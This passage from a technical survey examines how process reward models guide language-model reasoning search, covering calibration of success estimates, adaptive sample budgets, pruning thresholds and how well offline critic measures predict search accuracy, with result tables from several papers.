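The formula covers only finding a correct sample. Unless the program can check answers, it also has to select the right one, and the critic's precision limits how often it succeeds. Park and colleagues report that a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model solved 67.3% of MATH500 problems with one sample. When the critic ReasonEval-7B chose among 64 samples, accuracy fell to 53.0%.

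### How far off the scores are

Park and colleagues built a dataset for measuring and correcting success estimates. They took 500 questions from the MATH training set, and each policy wrote eight solutions to each question. They estimated every prefix's success probability from eight rollouts by the same policy.

They tested six policies: two general Llama models, two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and two models trained on R1's output. The main critic was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The test sets were MATH500, which resembles the calibration data, and 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. This table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after their correction.

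| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Overestimates account for 97–99% of the original Brier score on AIME and 71–92% on MATH500. The critic, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, overestimates partly because it was trained to judge whether steps are correct rather than whether the policy will succeed.

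The lowest ECE in the table is for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems with one sample, so a critic that scored every prefix at 0 would probably have an equally low ECE. Some large errors also remain after the correction. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, the average calibration error, which counts every score group equally, is still 0.40. High-scoring prefixes are rare there, but their scores are far off.

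### Why rescaling fell short

Park and colleagues first tried three standard corrections: temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed success rate of its group. All three convert a given score into the same new score for every prefix. If the critic gives 0.9 both to an easy prefix with a success probability of 0.9 and to a hard one with a success probability of 0.3, the best these corrections can do is score both at about 0.6.

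These corrections often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the critic overestimated fairly consistently. They typically failed on AIME, because the conversion that suited MATH problems was wrong for harder ones. This failure is compatible with the good results from Platt scaling described earlier, because those test solutions had the same mix of problems as the labelled ones.

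Park and colleagues' own correction fine-tunes the critic, which can then use the question and the step's position as well as the old score. The fine-tuning changes only a few parameters, and a single pass gives both the original and the corrected score, so the program can set the budget with the corrected score and rank the answers with the original one.

### Why a lower bound can work better than a mean

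Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead to too few samples. Suppose a critic scores a group of prefixes at 0.5, but half of them have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. For C = 0.99, the formula gives seven samples. At least one of the seven succeeds almost every time for the easy prefixes but only 52% of the time for the hard ones, for an average of 76%. The easy prefixes can't make up for the shortfall because their success rate can't exceed 100%.

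If we use 0.1, the lower end of the group, we draw 44 samples and bring even the hard prefixes to 99%. But 37 of those samples are extra, and nearly all of them are wasted on the easy prefixes.

Park and colleagues train their critic to output such lower bounds by **quantile regression**. For each prefix, it predicts three values that the measured success rate should fall below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. For the 10% value, the training loss is 0.9 times the error when the prediction is too high and 0.1 times the error when it is too low. Raising the prediction slightly therefore adds 0.9 times the increase to the loss for every similar prefix whose rate is below the prediction, and subtracts 0.1 times the increase for every one whose rate is above it. These changes cancel out when 10% of the rates are below the prediction.

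They also prove that if the bound is at or below the true success probability in a share 1 − δ of cases, the chance of at least one success is at least C(1 − δ). With C = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, that is 89%. This guarantee assumes that the number of samples has no cap and that new prefixes resemble the held-out ones used to set the bound, so it doesn't cover a bound set on MATH and used on AIME.

Rollout noise makes these bounds lower than necessary. Suppose every prefix in a group has a success probability of exactly 0.3. With eight rollouts each, the measured rate is 0 for 6% of them and 1/8 for another 20%, so the 10% value is 0.125. The program then requests 35 samples when 13 would be enough. If the success probability is below 0.25, more than 10% of prefixes have no successes in eight rollouts, so the 10% value is 0 and the program requests the maximum number of samples allowed. More rollouts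 per prefix would reduce the problem.

A program that can check each answer as it arrives can instead update its estimate after every failure. In the mixed group above, the first sample succeeds half the time. After two failures, the prefix is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the next sample has only a 0.11 chance of succeeding.

### Adaptive budgets in practice

In Park and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, the critic scores the question before the policy writes anything. The program puts that score into the formula with C = 0.99 and draws the resulting number of samples, up to 64. With the corrected critic, it uses the 10% value as the score. The original critic then ranks the answers in every case. In the table, "budget" is the average number of samples drawn with the corrected critic, divided by 64.

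| Problems and policy | One sample | Best-of-64 | Adaptive, original | Adaptive, corrected | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| MATH500, R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
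| MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| AIME, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 100% |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 97% |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 94% |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
| AIME, R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 18.3% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 97% |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

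On MATH500, the corrected critic reduced the number of samples by between a third and three quarters and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The original critic's scores led to about one sample per question, so the policies did no better than with a single attempt. This low number implies that the original critic scored nearly every question at 0.99 or above.

That makes it a weak baseline, since a critic trained to find errors has nothing to score before the first step. Uncorrected scores from Math-Shepherd, which was trained using rollouts, led to between five and six samples per MATH500 question. Correcting the scores raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3% but took much more compute. For both Qwen models, though, the uncorrected scores gave about one point higher accuracy with fewer samples.

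The adaptive budgets on AIME saved almost no samples, and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. R1-Qwen-7B lost 8.7 points, or about five problems, while using 96% of the samples. Some of this is chance, since Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 samples under both methods but solved no problems under one and one under the other.

Park and colleagues' tables compare adaptive budgets with 64 samples per question, not with a fixed budget of the same average size. They don't show how much of the saving comes from adapting to each question and how much comes from 64 samples being more than most questions need.

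#### Beam search

The fixed beam search keeps eight prefixes and generates eight next steps for each. Park and colleagues adapt it by varying either the number of next steps per prefix or the number of prefixes kept. In the first version, if the lowest bound among the eight prefixes is 0.2, the formula gives 21 samples, so three next steps per prefix are enough. In the second, if the best prefix has a bound of 0.5, the formula gives seven samples, so eight next steps from that prefix alone are enough.

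| Problems and policy | Fixed beam | Vary prefixes kept (compute) | Vary next steps (compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 53.6% | 51.8% (90%) | 53.2% (99%) |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | 65.0% (53%) | 67.4% (67%) |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 86.8% | 85.4% (53%) | 85.6% (58%) |
| MATH500, R1-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 83.2% (36%) | 85.4% (40%) |
| AIME, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7% | 1.7% (104%) | 1.7% (106%) |
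| AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7% | 15.0% (65%) | 18.3% (74%) |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 13.3% | 20.0% (36%) | 31.7% (45%) |

On MATH500, adapting the beam usually cut compute by a third to a half for the Llama and Qwen policies, with little change in accuracy. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved two to four fewer problems than with the fixed beam, and Llama-3.2-1B used slightly more compute.

The R1-trained policies did far better with the smaller search. R1-Llama-8B gained 15 points on MATH500, or about 76 problems, which is too many to be chance. The gain may come from having fewer candidates, which gives the critic fewer opportunities to pick an overestimated one, but nobody tested this. Each result comes from a single run that applied the critic only at every fifth step to save time.

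### Learning how reliable each score is

A score of 0.5 may mean that the critic is sure the policy succeeds half the time, or that it can't tell a good prefix from a bad one. BetaPRM, by Li and colleagues, separates the two by predicting a whole distribution over the success probability. It uses a Beta distribution, which has a mean μ and a concentration κ. The standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

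With μ = 0.7, σ is about 0.20 when κ = 4 and 0.05 when κ = 99.

The training data records how many of 16 rollouts succeeded from each prefix. An ordinary PRM treats 8 out of 16 as a target of exactly 0.5. BetaPRM predicts a distribution over the success probability and learns to make the observed count likely under it, accounting for the randomness of 16 rollouts. Quantile regression on measured rates doesn't account for this randomness. An extra penalty lowers the concentration of BetaPRM's predicted distribution when its mean disagrees with the observed rate.

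The number of samples needed depends heavily on the distribution of the success probability. If the probability is certainly 0.5, seven samples give a 99% chance of at least one success. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its mean is still 0.5, but all n samples fail with probability 1/(n + 1), so the policy needs 99 samples for the same chance.

Li and colleagues use the distribution differently, to decide when to stop a best-of-16 search:

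1. The policy writes four solutions. Each solution's score is the average of μ − 0.5σ over its steps.
2. The program puts a margin of 0.3 times the average σ on either side of each score.
3. If the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the program takes the rival with the highest upper limit and cuts it just before its first weak step, or before its most uncertain step if none is weak. The policy writes four new continuations from there, and the test repeats until there are 16 solutions.

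For example, suppose the leader scores 0.80 and the closest rival 0.72. If σ averages 0.10 for both, the leader's lower limit is 0.77 and the rival's upper limit is 0.75, so the search stops. If σ averages 0.20, the limits are 0.74 and 0.78, so the search continues.

On four sets of questions about images, this method used 17–34% fewer tokens than a fixed best-of-16 search and was 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points more accurate. Without early stopping, its accuracy was the same as the fixed search's or lower, possibly because more candidates gave the critic more chances to select a bad one.

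Li and colleagues also ran the procedure with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. Ignoring uncertainty saved the most tokens but lowered accuracy, for example from 62.1% to 58.8% on MathVista.

This rule stops the search when one solution is clearly ahead, even if that solution is probably wrong. For example, it would stop with a leader at 0.30 and rivals near 0.10, although another sample might well be better. A learned reliability estimate also doesn't make the mean well calibrated. Qiao and colleagues point out that BetaPRM doesn't correct for a change of policy, so it can still overestimate success when a weaker policy runs the search. BetaPRM's concentration reflects how predictable the training rollouts were, so it may be high for a prefix that a weaker policy can't complete.

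Uncertainty can also improve the choice of which prefixes to keep. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) starts from the observation that, on grade-school problems with a sample size of 16, beam search guided by an ordinary value function found correct answers to fewer problems than repeated sampling did.

### Scoring changes instead of levels

Language models that judge their own work tend to give it high scores. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to counter this by asking the model for the change that each step brings. Their budget-aware value tree search answers questions that need several Wikipedia searches, under a strict limit on searches and tokens. One language model acts as both policy and critic, without extra training.

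Every question starts at 1 on a scale of 1 to 10. After each step, the critic gives a whole number from −4 to +4, which the program adds to the current value. If the first search finds half the evidence and gets +4, the value rises to 5. If the next search repeats it and gets −1, the value falls to 4. When a step brings no gain, the program prompts the policy to try a different direction, and when the value reaches 8, it prompts the policy to answer.

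The program divides these values by 10 and chooses which prefix to extend at random, with probability proportional to

V^(1/r),

where V is the prefix's value and r is the share of the budget that remains. With values of 0.8 and 0.4, it chooses the better prefix 67% of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget is left. If both values were too high by 0.2, these figures would be 63% and 89%, although the ranking would be the same. Doubling or halving every value would change nothing, because only their ratio matters.

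With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the method answered 33.8% of questions exactly right with five searches, averaged over four benchmarks. A majority vote over independent attempts reached 19.4% with five searches and 33.4% with twenty.

Li, Deng and colleagues also added the components one at a time, with a limit of ten searches. The majority vote scored 26.8%, a tree that chose prefixes at random scored 21.5%, the tree with step values scored 30.9%, and the full method scored 38.8%. They didn't compare scoring changes with scoring levels or measure calibration, so the experiment doesn't show that scoring changes reduces overconfidence. Scoring changes could even increase it. If the critic overrates every step by one point, the value is five points too high after five steps, and the rule for when to answer still depends on the level.

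They prove that with a large enough budget the search will very probably reach a value of 8, provided some path gains at least a fixed amount at every step. They do not prove that the answer it reaches is correct.

### Dividing a budget between problems

The sample-number formula is applied to each problem separately, so when many problems share one budget, most of it can go to problems that the policy will almost certainly fail. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the hardest problems the most samples, and suggest that a system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass these problems to a stronger model.

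The best way to divide a shared budget depends on how much one more sample adds. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the first k samples fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1).

| Success probability | Added by the 4th sample | Added by the 16th sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.003 |
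| 0.50 | 0.063 | under 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The best plan keeps giving the next sample to whichever problem gains most from it. Bae shows that this gives no samples to problems whose success probability p is below some threshold, the most to moderately hard problems, and few to easy ones. For example, if a sample must raise the chance of solving a problem by about 0.05 to be worth drawing, a problem with p = 0.13 gets about seven samples, one with p = 0.5 about four, one with p = 0.9 about two, and one with p below 0.05 none.

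Bae then tested Park and colleagues' formula with a shared budget averaging 16 samples per problem. The program used the true success probabilities, so calibration was perfect. The last column shows how much of the possible gain over splitting the budget equally the formula achieved.

| Problems and policy | Average success probability | Possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 points | 0% |
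| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 points | 93% |

On hard problems, then, the formula makes poor use of even perfect probabilities. These policies are old and mostly small, but a set of problems is hard in this sense when the success probability is low relative to the budget, which can happen with any policy.

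If a program can check answers, it can drop each problem once solved and choose the next one to try. Without information to tell the unsolved problems apart, it can do no better than take them in turn. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems to tell them apart, which raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%.

The gain shrank as Bae added noise to the past results. The gain was about 12 points when the noisy results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true success probabilities, 4 points at 0.67, and negative at 0.29. Strong language models also rated the problems' difficulty after reading them, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.36–0.40 with the Pythia models' success probabilities and added at most 1.7 points. On the hard problems, the gain also fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost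 vanished when it accepted 5%.

### When the policy or the problems change

A critic's calibration can get worse because the policy has changed or because the problems have. Park and colleagues' figures for the uncorrected critic show both effects. A developer can separate them by measuring calibration with the new policy on the old problems and with the old policy on the new problems.

The search can also change which prefixes the critic sees. Zheng and colleagues warn that a critic with high accuracy on a fixed test set may not be calibrated well enough to prune the unusual and often wrong paths that a search explores.

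If some problems have known answers, you can use the sample-number formula to test the scores. Among the problems where the program ordered enough samples for C = 0.99 without reaching its cap, at least 99% should have a correct sample. If only 80 out of 100 do, the scores are too high.

Comparing sampled completions can reveal a critic's large overestimates even when the correct answers are unknown. If a policy succeeds with probability p, two independent samples are both correct with probability p². They may also agree on a wrong answer, so the rate of agreement is at least p². Suppose a critic's scores average 0.9 over many prefixes, but pairs of completions from the same prefix agree only 40% of the time. The average success probability is then at most √0.4, or about 0.63. High agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a policy can make the same mistake repeatedly.

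*AERA* (2026) describes a cautious way to set a stopping rule when scores don't carry over between datasets. The program draws 4 answers, then 8, and so on up to 128, and at each stage a small model estimates whether continuing is worthwhile. The developer uses a separate calibration set to choose the threshold that uses the least compute while keeping accuracy within a fixed margin of what always drawing 128 achieves. If no threshold meets the margin, the program draws all 128. The calibration set has to resemble the problems in use, so a new policy or a new kind of problem requires a new calibration set.

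## Choosing a critic, a threshold and the measures to report

Which measure of a critic matters most depends on what the search does with the scores.

| What the search decides | Measure to check first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to drop a prefix for good | Recall at each depth | A dropped prefix can't come back, and misses compound along a path. |
| Which K prefixes to keep in a beam | Ranking among rivals for the same problem | Candidates compete with each other, so a score that mostly reflects the problem's difficulty doesn't help. |
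| Which finished answer to submit | Precision at the base rate of the problems in use | With many samples, the share of accepted answers that are right limits the solve rate. |
| How much to compute | Calibration on the prefixes that the search visits | The program calculates the number of samples from the size of the score. |

Many searches make more than one of these decisions. A beam search that ends by submitting one answer needs a critic that does well on both the second and third rows.

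Few benchmarks test how well a critic ranks competing candidates, and *MPBench* notes that earlier ones lack the tree-structured data this requires. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 984 test cases for agents that call software tools. Each case contains the history so far, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, and the critic has to pick the correct one. Many general PRMs and open language models struggled to exceed 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Beam search is a harder test because a good candidate competes with several others at once. Developers can measure this directly by labelling the candidates from their own search and counting how often a good one is among the critic's top K.

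Whether a critic can score an unfinished attempt also matters when choosing one. The critic in *GPRM* (2026) judges each step using the steps that follow it, so a step-by-step search would have to complete every candidate before scoring it.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose that continuing a bad prefix wastes an amount c, and dropping a good one loses an amount L. If a calibrated critic scores a prefix at s, keeping it costs (1 − s)c on average and dropping it costs sL. Keeping it is cheaper when (1 − s)c is less than sL, which gives the rule

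keep the prefix if s > c / (c + L).

If L is 19 times c, the threshold is 1/20 = 0.05. Of 20 prefixes scored 0.05, about 19 are bad and one is good, so continuing the bad ones does as much harm as dropping the good one.

L depends on which other prefixes the search has kept. If they would still lead to the right answer 90% of the time, dropping this one loses only a tenth as much, so L falls to 1.9c and the threshold rises to 0.34. A search with a single path needs a much lower threshold than one with many good alternatives.

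The scores have to be calibrated near the threshold, and a low overall ECE doesn't guarantee this. If only 1% of the prefixes scored just above 0.05 are good, the search spends 99c on bad prefixes for every 19c it saves.

### A threshold from a recall target

Choosing a threshold to meet a recall target doesn't require calibrated scores. To pass about 99% of good steps, the developer scores a held-out set of good steps and sets the threshold at the 1st percentile of those scores, which is roughly the tenth-lowest score in a set of 1,000.

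If errors are independent, keeping 90% of correct ten-step solutions requires a recall of about 0.99 per step. If errors are correlated, it is better to set the threshold using whole solutions. The developer records the lowest step score in each held-out correct solution and sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of these minimums. About 90% of similar correct solutions will then pass every check, however the errors are correlated.

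The developer should also check recall at each depth, or set a separate threshold for each.

High recall is of little use if the critic accepts nearly everything. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe ThinkPRM, a critic that writes out its reasoning before judging a solution. They warn that the scores of such critics tend to cluster near 0 and 1. If more than 1% of good steps score close to 0, a recall of 99% requires a threshold close to 0, at which the critic also accepts many bad steps.

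Published thresholds are often chosen for purposes other than pruning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the threshold with the best F1 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does the same with ProcessBench's MATH problems for critics that output unrestricted numbers. That is reasonable for comparing critics on a benchmark, but F1 doesn't account for how much more harm it does to drop a good step than to continue a bad one, so a developer shouldn't reuse these thresholds for pruning.

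### How many good steps to test

If a critic's recall were exactly 0.99, it would accept n independent good steps in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

A critic that accepts all 299 good steps in a test has a recall above 0.99 at 95% confidence. If it rejects one good step, the test needs 473 good steps to reach the same bound, and if it rejects two, the test needs 628.

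These numbers apply only if the developer fixed the threshold before the test. A threshold set at the 1st percentile of scores in a sample of good steps has only about an even chance of giving a true recall of at least 0.99. To get 95% confidence from the same sample, the developer can set the threshold at a lower score, such as the lowest of 299 good steps or the fifth-lowest of 1,000.

The 299 steps should come from 299 different problems so that they are independent. Testing ten depths separately takes 2,990 good steps, but the same 299 problems can supply one step at each depth.

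### A filter followed by a ranker

Two critics can run in sequence. A high-recall critic with a low threshold first removes the candidates that are clearly bad, and a more discriminating critic then ranks the rest. A weighted sum of the critics' scores, like the one in AlphaLLM, instead lets a high score from one critic outweigh a low score from the other.

Suppose one good candidate competes with seven bad ones, and the filter removes four of the bad ones. With the normally distributed noise used earlier, the chance that the good candidate ranks first rises from 71% to 82%. If the filter's recall is 0.99, the overall chance is about 81%. This gain requires the two critics to make different mistakes, because removing only candidates the ranker would have put last anyway does not change which candidate ranks first.

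The order also depends on the resources each critic needs. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) considers a reward model that takes few resources to run and a verifier that takes many. The verifier's verdict defines correctness. In that setting, it makes sense to rank the answers first and verify only the promising ones. The useful quantity is the probability that an answer with a given score passes the verifier. Finding a correct answer takes two checks on average if that probability is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.1.

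#### Verifier-first beam search

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact program as the filter. The policy writes each step as a structured operation with named inputs, a result and units. The program repeats the calculation and drops the step if the types, numbers or units are wrong. A PRM then ranks the remaining candidates.

The PRM was trained on steps that pass the filter but use the wrong formula or variable. For example, a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s has a kinetic energy of 9 joules. If a step calculates the object's momentum as 6 kg·m/s instead, the arithmetic is correct but the step doesn't answer a question about energy, so the PRM has to rank it lower.

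The main test was a PRM-guided best-of-8 search on six sets of math problems, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. Average accuracy was 47.8% with the PRM alone and 51.5% with the filter added. Each figure is a mean over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less. A majority vote over eight attempts scored 48.1%, so the PRM improved on majority voting only with the filter.

The filter also saved compute, because the PRM had 28% fewer candidates to score in a beam of eight prefixes. On MATH, a filtered search with 22 prefixes scored 85.6%, while an ordinary PRM search with 16 prefixes and about the same compute scored 82.3%. The gain is 3.3 points, but the paper's text reports a gain of 4.5 points with 28 prefixes.

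These results show that the filter helps the PRM, but not how much the PRM adds to the filter, because Zi and colleagues report no search that uses the filter alone. Their component-by-component test measures ProcessBench F1 instead of search accuracy.

They don't report the filter's recall either, and it may not be high. The program allows a relative error of only 0.00001, so it would reject a step that rounds 1/3 to 0.333. It also can't check every kind of step. On geometry problems, it left 38.5% of operations to the PRM, and the system's advantage over a standard PRM was 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 in algebra and calculus.

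#### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine a critic of correctness with a critic of success, as BiRM does, but they sample steps instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. The policy proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α,

where V is the probability that the step is correct, Q is the predicted success probability, and α sets how strict the program is. If V and Q are both 0.9 and α is 10, the program accepts the step 12% of the time. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five attempts this way and takes a majority vote.

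The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and both critics came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Search | Correctness only | Success only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Beam search with majority vote | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Sampling, α = 5 | 61.0% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
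| Sampling, α = 10 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

The full method's best result, 63.1%, is 2.4 points above the best of the main baselines, but little of that gain comes from combining the critics, since the critic of success alone reached 62.4% with α = 10. In plain beam search, combining the critics gave accuracy 5 points lower than the critic of success alone.

Even the gain of 0.7 points may come from stricter selection. Multiplying two scores before raising them to a power lowers the acceptance rate, so two critics are stricter than one at the same α. Two critics at α = 5 are a closer match for one at α = 10, and they reach 61.9%, no better than the 62.4% from the critic of success alone. Fadeeva and colleagues don't report either critic alone at α = 20, the natural comparison for the best result.

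Beam search with the correctness critic alone did worse than a single attempt with no critic, which scored 47.9%. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. On a problem about a sequence, the beam kept choosing steps that wrote out more terms. Each step was correct and scored about 1.0, but none brought the solution closer to the answer.

### Whether offline measures predict search results

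Khalifa and colleagues report ThinkPRM's results on both error detection and guided search. Their F1 scores appear to measure yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, since random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench, so they are not comparable with the earlier ProcessBench scores. Training on 1,000 written verifications raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's F1 on OlympiadBench from 5.0 to 76.3. Much of that gain came from giving usable verdicts, which the untrained model failed to do for 51% of solutions.

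The trained model also guided beam search better than the untrained one. It beat a conventional PRM, built from the same base model with 712,000 step labels, by about 5 percentage points, but the search test had only 100 problems, so the difference is about five problems. ThinkPRM typically wrote 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per verification, so it used far more compute at the same beam width. Khalifa and colleagues don't calculate a correlation between error detection and search accuracy.

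Zi and colleagues' paper has enough data for a rough one. It lists ProcessBench F1 and guided-search accuracy for ten earlier PRMs.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Guided-search accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 46.8% |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 70.4 | 49.4% |
| PRM800K critic, 7B | 56.5 | 43.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 44.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 41.0 | 40.4% |
| Math-PSA-7B | 40.3 | 44.5% |
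| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 38.4 | 43.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 42.8% |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 42.9% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 43.0% |

The rank correlation is about 0.71, but with ten critics the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Without the top two critics, the correlation falls to 0.45. F1 combines the share of errors found and the share of flawless solutions passed. Averaged over the four subsets, the first has a rank correlation of 0.71 with search accuracy and the second only 0.21. A search that prunes by threshold would probably depend more on the second.

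F1 is a poor guide for choosing among the best critics. The PRM in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) had a lower F1 than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (69.5 against 73.5) but scored higher in guided search (48.3% against 46.8%). *SAPO* (2026) found that step accuracy kept rising over several rounds of critic training while best-of-N accuracy fell.

Results from training are more mixed. In *PRIME* (2026), a verifier's accuracy explained over 90% of the variation in the performance of policies trained on its verdicts, but the study compared only five verifiers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that errors in selecting between candidates predicted the effects of training, but overall reward accuracy did not. Neither result applies directly to search, where the policy doesn't learn from the critic's mistakes. *Aletheia* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy over lists of candidates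 predicts best-of-N performance better than accuracy over pairs does, though still weakly.

Offline measures are good enough to rule out a very weak critic. They are not good enough to choose between two strong ones.

### Judging a critic by solve rate alone

Given these weak correlations, a developer might skip the offline measures and compare critics only by how many problems the search solves with a fixed amount of compute. This comparison measures what the user wants and requires no step labels. It also accounts for correlated errors and the compute used to run the critic, both of which offline tests usually leave out.

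But a solve rate doesn't show which error to fix. In these two invented systems, the solve rate is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on success at the previous stage.

| | Policy writes a path to the right answer | Path survives pruning | Program submits the right answer | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| System 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

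System 1 needs a lower pruning threshold or a wider beam, while System 2 needs a better way to choose the final answer. Lowering the threshold in System 2 could make it worse by adding more wrong answers to choose from.

*FineVerify* (2026) supports measuring these stages separately. In its tests on search agents, one model's single-attempt accuracy was below 80% on every benchmark, but its selection accuracy stayed above 80%, so its limited ability to produce answers didn't mean it was bad at checking them.

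A solve rate also applies only to the policy, problems and budget used to measure it. The best approach is to use step measures to find the fault and the solve rate to check that the fix worked.

### Choosing between two critics

Suppose a beam search runs for ten rounds. In each round it scores eight candidates and keeps four, and at the end it submits the highest-scoring attempt. A developer labels candidates from this search and gets these results for two critics (the results are invented for this example).

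| | Critic C | Critic D |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Area under ROC curve, all problems pooled | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Beam keeps a good candidate, rounds 1–5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Beam keeps a good candidate, rounds 6–10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Right answer submitted if in the final four | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The rates for each round count only searches that still had a good prefix, so they can be multiplied. If the policy always writes at least one good continuation of a good prefix, the predicted solve rates are

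- *Critic C:* 0.99⁵ × 0.93⁵ × 0.90 ≈ 0.60
- *Critic D:* 0.98¹⁰ × 0.80 ≈ 0.65.

D is the better choice, although C has the better ECE and ROC area. This search only ranks candidates, so D's poor calibration does no harm unless the developer also uses the scores to set the number of samples.

Using D during the search and C for the final choice might do better still. If C selects equally well among the attempts D keeps, the predicted solve rate is 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.74.

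Accounting for compute could reverse the choice. Suppose D is so slow that the search can score only half as many candidates with the same compute, and the beam then keeps a good one in 95% of rounds. D's predicted solve rate falls to 0.95¹⁰ × 0.80 ≈ 0.48, which makes C the better choice. The developer should run C, D and the combination on the same new problems with equal total compute before deciding.

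### What to report

A report on a critic should state:

- what counts as a good step, who or what labelled the steps, and which class is positive
- the policy, the problems and the search that produced the test prefixes, and whether the critic saw any later steps
- the threshold, how the developer chose it, and on which data
- the base rate, recall and false positive rate at that threshold, by difficulty and depth, with the number of good and bad steps in each group
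- how often a good candidate stays in the beam when it competes with rivals for the same problem
- the Brier score and ECE on prefixes that the search kept, with the grouping and the number of rollouts per prefix
- the solve rate at a fixed total compute that includes the critic's own, alongside best-of-N selection and a majority vote
- results for each critic alone, if the search combines several
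- confidence intervals from resampling whole problems.
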